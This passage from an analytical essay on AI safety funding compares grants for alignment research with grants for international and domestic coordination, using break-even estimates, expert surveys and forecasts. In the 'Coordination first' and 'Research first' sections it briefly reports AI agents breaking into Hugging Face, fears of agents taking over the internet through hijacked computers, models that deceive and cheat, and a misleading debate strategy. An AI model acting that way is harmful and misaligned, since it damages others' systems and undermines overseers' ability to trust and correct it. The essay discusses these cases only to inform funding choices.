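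The sum happens to match the $10 million in the running example. If all of it went towards a budget target worth $5 billion, the chance of an agreement would have to rise by 4.2 to 17 percentage points, based on the historical values of q. If only a fifth did, the chance would have to rise by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The other projects would then need other benefits, such as better safety rules, to justify their funding.

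A fund the size of the Alignment Project could not justify a campaign on this scale. With a q of 0.3, another $36 million fund would add about $11 million of research. To be worth funding, a $10 million campaign would have to raise the chance of such a fund being created by 74 percentage points, while a $200,000 grant for drafting and negotiating would have to raise it by 1.5. There is no sign that a foundation had to pay for such a campaign to create the Alignment Project, since a government institute set it up and charities joined as backers.

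A fund of $500 million is a more worthwhile target. About 25 countries have signed the September appeal, the Paris Declaration or both, so each would have to pay $20 million on average. Some likely members, including Canada, Britain and Australia, already contribute to the Alignment Project. Canada signed both texts, Britain signed the Paris Declaration and Australia signed the appeal. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also back the project and signed in Paris.

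Enlarging the existing fund would probably be easier than negotiating a new treaty, since the British institute already has reviewers and a list of good proposals it could not fund. By the earlier estimates, a $2 million grant for this work would break even if it raised the chance of a $500 million fund by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. However, most of these countries have only signed declarations, and a finance ministry may treat a request for $20 million very differently from a request to sign a declaration.

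### What the record implies for Δp

Three years without a large spending agreement is weak evidence about the chance of one. If that chance were 6% over five years, the rough historical estimate, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 96%. If it were 20% a year, the chance of seeing none would still be 51%. The lack of an agreement therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one.

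Δp also depends on how close governments are to agreeing without the grant. A grant that changes a few minds matters most when the outcome is in doubt. The table shows how much a grant would have to multiply the odds of an agreement (the chance of an agreement divided by the chance of none) to add 4.2 percentage points, the low end for a budget target.

| Chance of an agreement without the grant | Chance with the grant | The odds must rise by a factor of |
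|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.4 |
| 6% | 10.2% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 54.2% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 99.2% | 6.5 |

People can read the events of 2026 in opposite ways. Within about seven weeks, leaders of about 25 countries signed a text on AI safety, six American companies accepted audits, and the US and Chinese governments agreed on a communication channel for incidents. An optimist would conclude that governments now take the danger seriously and lack only a costed proposal, which a donor could supply cheaply.

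A pessimist would point out that the same governments chose commitments that set no spending amounts. Trump turned down joint work with China within days of the summit, and the only existing fund did not hold its promised second round. On this view, the chance of a spending agreement is near the top of the table, and a donor would need to persuade far more than a few people.

Even if some governments are ready to pay for AI safety, a grant to promote international coordination may add little, because those governments may pay without outside help. Signing a declaration doesn't show that a government is ready to pay, since one that never would can sign about as easily.

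It makes more sense to estimate the chance of each agreement separately. The chance that the United States and China agree on joint spending looks close to the 1% row, at least while Trump rejects joint work. A larger fund among the Alignment Project's current backers and a few more governments is more plausible, with perhaps a 10% to 30% chance over five years. That range is a judgement, based mainly on some of the members already paying.

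Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. If the British government proposes a sum and a way to divide it, the reactions of other finance ministries would be an early sign of their willingness to pay for AI safety, and much more informative than another declaration. A donor who wants to influence that proposal would need to pay for the drafting before the negotiations start.

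## How funders and researchers judge the choice

Nobody has measured how much a grant changes the odds of an agreement, or how much a dollar of research lowers the risk, so donors have to judge both. Most funders and researchers who have published their views want more research and more coordination, but they disagree about which is more urgent. They nearly always use "coordination" to mean restraint coordination, and very few discuss spending coordination separately.

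### Research first

The founders of Resolution say it is unclear whether alignment research will be ready when superintelligence arrives, which they think could happen within a few years. They say AI companies mostly correct the faults they see, and have no principled reason to expect their models to behave well in situations they cannot test.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution and previously at the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours about a model Google DeepMind had in about 2022. It was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but after researchers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that newer models generalise better, but thinks developers should not rely on this.

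A second example is debate, a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. When OpenAI tried this with human debaters and physics problems, one winning strategy was to make a long, false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Irving says nobody has a good solution yet. An international agreement could pay for work on this problem or allow more time for it, but developers will need a solution regardless of what governments sign.

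RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also puts research first. Its founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, argue that tests can find failures but cannot show that an important kind of failure is absent. They want safety properties that engineers can analyse before deployment. They also think the field needs to influence policy.

Research grants can move quickly. Resolution got its grant from Coefficient Giving six weeks after their first conversation. But Resolution needs two years to reach its planned 40 to 80 staff, and Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years (Reed, 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*). Resolution hopes automated research will make up for the lack of time, but its founders are not confident it will. They also say experienced researchers are scarce and their own hiring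 may worsen the shortage. They say no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

### Coordination first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety work cannot keep up unless companies slow down. Two developments persuaded him. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

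Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

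In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing AI development, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes one or two extra years of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

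Funders can express the extra time in dollars of research. If the world spends $1.25 billion a year on comparable safety research, as in the earlier examples, a one-year slowdown allows $1.25 billion more research before the dangerous period. A $10 million grant for talks would break even if it raised the chance of such a slowdown by 0.64 percentage points, whereas talks on a budget target would need a rise of 4.2 to 17 points. This estimate assumes that the slowdown comes in time and that funders keep paying. It also leaves out the harm if a less careful rival catches up.

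Irving also wants to slow down now, and thinks that fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders could do it. But if nine people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only 13% of the time. The chance could be much higher if each would agree once sure that the others would too. Outside evaluators could provide some of that assurance, so Amodei's first step is useful for the other two steps.

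Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found that policymakers had mixed reactions.

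The best reply to Amodei is that one or two years may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, his plan would delay a disaster without preventing it.

### Domestic policy first

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks a domestic accord is better than waiting for an international agreement. The case for this view is that most of the few companies building the most capable models are in one country, whose government can bind them by law.

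Amodei also supports domestic rules. In June 2026 he proposed regulating advanced AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law, none of which is a spending requirement: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing.

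Some donors already act on this view. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the American midterm elections. Leading the Future, a committee opposed to AI regulation, had started with over $100 million but received no new donations in the latest quarter.

A law could also set a minimum for safety spending that courts would enforce. In a hypothetical example, the law requires $2 billion of safety research, and 30% of that is well spent and would not have happened without the law. A $10 million campaign would break even if it raised the law's chance of passing by 1.3 percentage points. Kang's estimates suggest that unopposed lobbying could raise the chance by up to four points, but this law would certainly have opponents.

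National safety institutes can also help with diplomacy. Irving recalls that other governments paid more attention to research by independent groups such as METR when the British institute presented it alongside its own. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because the companies already have so many that one more adds little.

Domestic institutions may still be too slow. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and only 5% expected regulators and courts to keep up with AI. National laws cannot bind foreign developers either, so Amodei also wants coordination with China, alongside controls on chip exports.

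The government might even become a developer, and it would then have to regulate its own project. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI system able to speed up AI research and development tenfold.

### A mixed portfolio

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the organization's grants into visibility (measuring what AI can do), safeguards (technical and policy protections) and capacity (people and institutions). Each category can serve both research and policy, so the scheme ranks neither above the other.

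Coefficient tells outside donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. It gives several reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some strong projects, and some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it.
- A policy group's influence depends on who pays for it. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having European funders.
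- Many grantees want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their money, so each dollar from elsewhere can bring in about one more from Good Ventures.
- Independent funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes.

These reasons apply more to policy than to research. If the multiple of two to five applied only to coordination grants, the break-even probability in the original example would fall from 0.32 percentage points to between 0.06 and 0.16. If the multiple applied only to research grants, the break-even probability would rise to between 0.64 and 1.6 points. An outside donor who trusts Coefficient's reasoning should therefore lean towards policy or coordination work, especially work that needs a funder with a different political or national background.

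Coefficient also argues that the whole field is short of money, because philanthropy gave about 20 times as much to climate work, but those totals don't measure how much good another dollar would do.

Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical research more valuable. The delay supports its case for independent funders, but also shows that even the best-informed funder can get the balance wrong.

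*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes a very different mix. Its anonymous writer, who gives away another donor's money, backs ambitious alignment theory and attempts to delay superintelligence. The writer mostly avoids model evaluations and AI control, both of which Coefficient counts among its successes. Two donors who believe in a mixed portfolio can therefore still agree on very few grants.

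### The beliefs behind the disagreement

| Question | Answer | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is left? | Two or three years | Research that can start now, and quick limits on development |
| | Ten years or more | Spending agreements and training researchers |
| How hard is alignment? | Present methods are nearly enough | Domestic rules that make developers use them |
| | Much harder than companies expect | Restraint coordination, with research to use the time |
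| How many developers matter? | A few in one country | Domestic policy |
| | Many in several countries | Wide agreements, and methods cheap enough for everyone to adopt |
| Will the United States and China agree? | Almost certainly not | Research and domestic policy |
| | The outcome is in doubt | Coordination between the two |
| | Yes, without a donor's help | Research |

Irving's range of estimates shows how much the time remaining matters. He expects superintelligence in two to three years but accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Suppose there is an even chance that it arrives within 2.5 years, and the yearly risk is constant. Money that arrives after five years is then worth a quarter as much as money available now, and the break-even probability in the original example rises from 0.32 to 1.3 percentage points. If there is instead an even chance that superintelligence arrives within 15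 years, the break-even probability rises to only 0.4 points.

The difficulty of alignment affects the choice between research and spending coordination less than one might expect, because it mostly changes v, which cancels out of the comparison. However, if only a very large programme could solve the problem, that would favour an agreement.

How hard it is to make AI safe matters far more to the case for restraint. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Some of his staff sound less confident. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned with that accusation, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

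Donors also disagree about how long the money will last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that major funders' wealth depends heavily on AI. Chen wrote his questions for a strategy meeting in October and collected comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Anthropic's Claude estimated the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

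If safety giving fell by 80% from $1.85 billion, the break-even probability in the earlier funding example would rise from 0.51 to about 1.1 percentage points, because direct grants would be scarcer and so more valuable. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding might instead be worth much less after a crash, which could be true if the crash also slowed AI development.

### Surveys and forecasts

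Expert surveys do not settle the choice, partly because they ask other questions. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers in industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical research for importance and tractability, then ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings. It did not compare technical research with governance. The ranking also does not account for how much money each area already receives, so it cannot show where additional money would do the most good.

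*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom only 9%, about ten people, worked in AI safety. A third of the sample had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help supervise more capable AI. AI experts in general may therefore be poor judges of safety research.

CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, is more relevant to coordination. Respondents ranked four possible worlds, defined by whether a few countries or many have advanced AI and whether its governance is coherent or fragmented. More than 80% expected fragmented governance in 2035. Respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, though not necessarily a likely one.

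In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents said that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. A treaty would do so almost by definition, but the expectation about accidents is more optimistic than the results of Milinski's experiment with simulated disasters. Respondents were more divided on anti-AI protests, with 44% expecting them to help and 35% expecting little effect.

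The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether the United States and China will sign any treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". The first row below comes from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which then had 19 forecasters. The second comes from its *US China AI Treaty* (2024) and the third from its *Forecasting AI Futures*.

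| Date of forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

A treaty on inspections would count even if it raised no money, but a joint research fund probably would not. The forecasts also predate the September 2026 summit. They are most useful for showing that such forecasts are too imprecise to measure the effect of a grant. The figure for 2030 fell by 19 percentage points in about seven months, more than four times the smallest rise that a $10 million grant for a budget target needs to produce to break even.

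### Shared opinions and interests

Some panels survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel completed three surveys in its first few months, each taking experts a median of 44 minutes. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's place among history's technologies. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, expected AI to matter more than they had the first time. Repeating a question shows how opinions change, but a second answer from the same people does not independently confirm the first.

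People who read the same essays and attend the same meetings also tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two respondents' errors, n respondents provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 respondents are worth about two independent ones, and five, the number who commented on Chen's questions, are worth 1.7.

Agreement among Coefficient Giving, Resolution and 80,000 Hours counts for less than agreement among independent organizations, because Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Irving. Coefficient also judges its own grants, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which could gain if new rules slowed its rivals. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, and Amodei's proposals would slow Anthropic too.

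A reply to the anonymous grantmaker's post describes a dilemma: grantmakers who ignore other funders' judgement run into adverse selection and overrate neglected projects, but those who follow it too closely count the same opinion twice. A funder can reduce this double counting by having its assessors write down their estimates before they see anyone else's.
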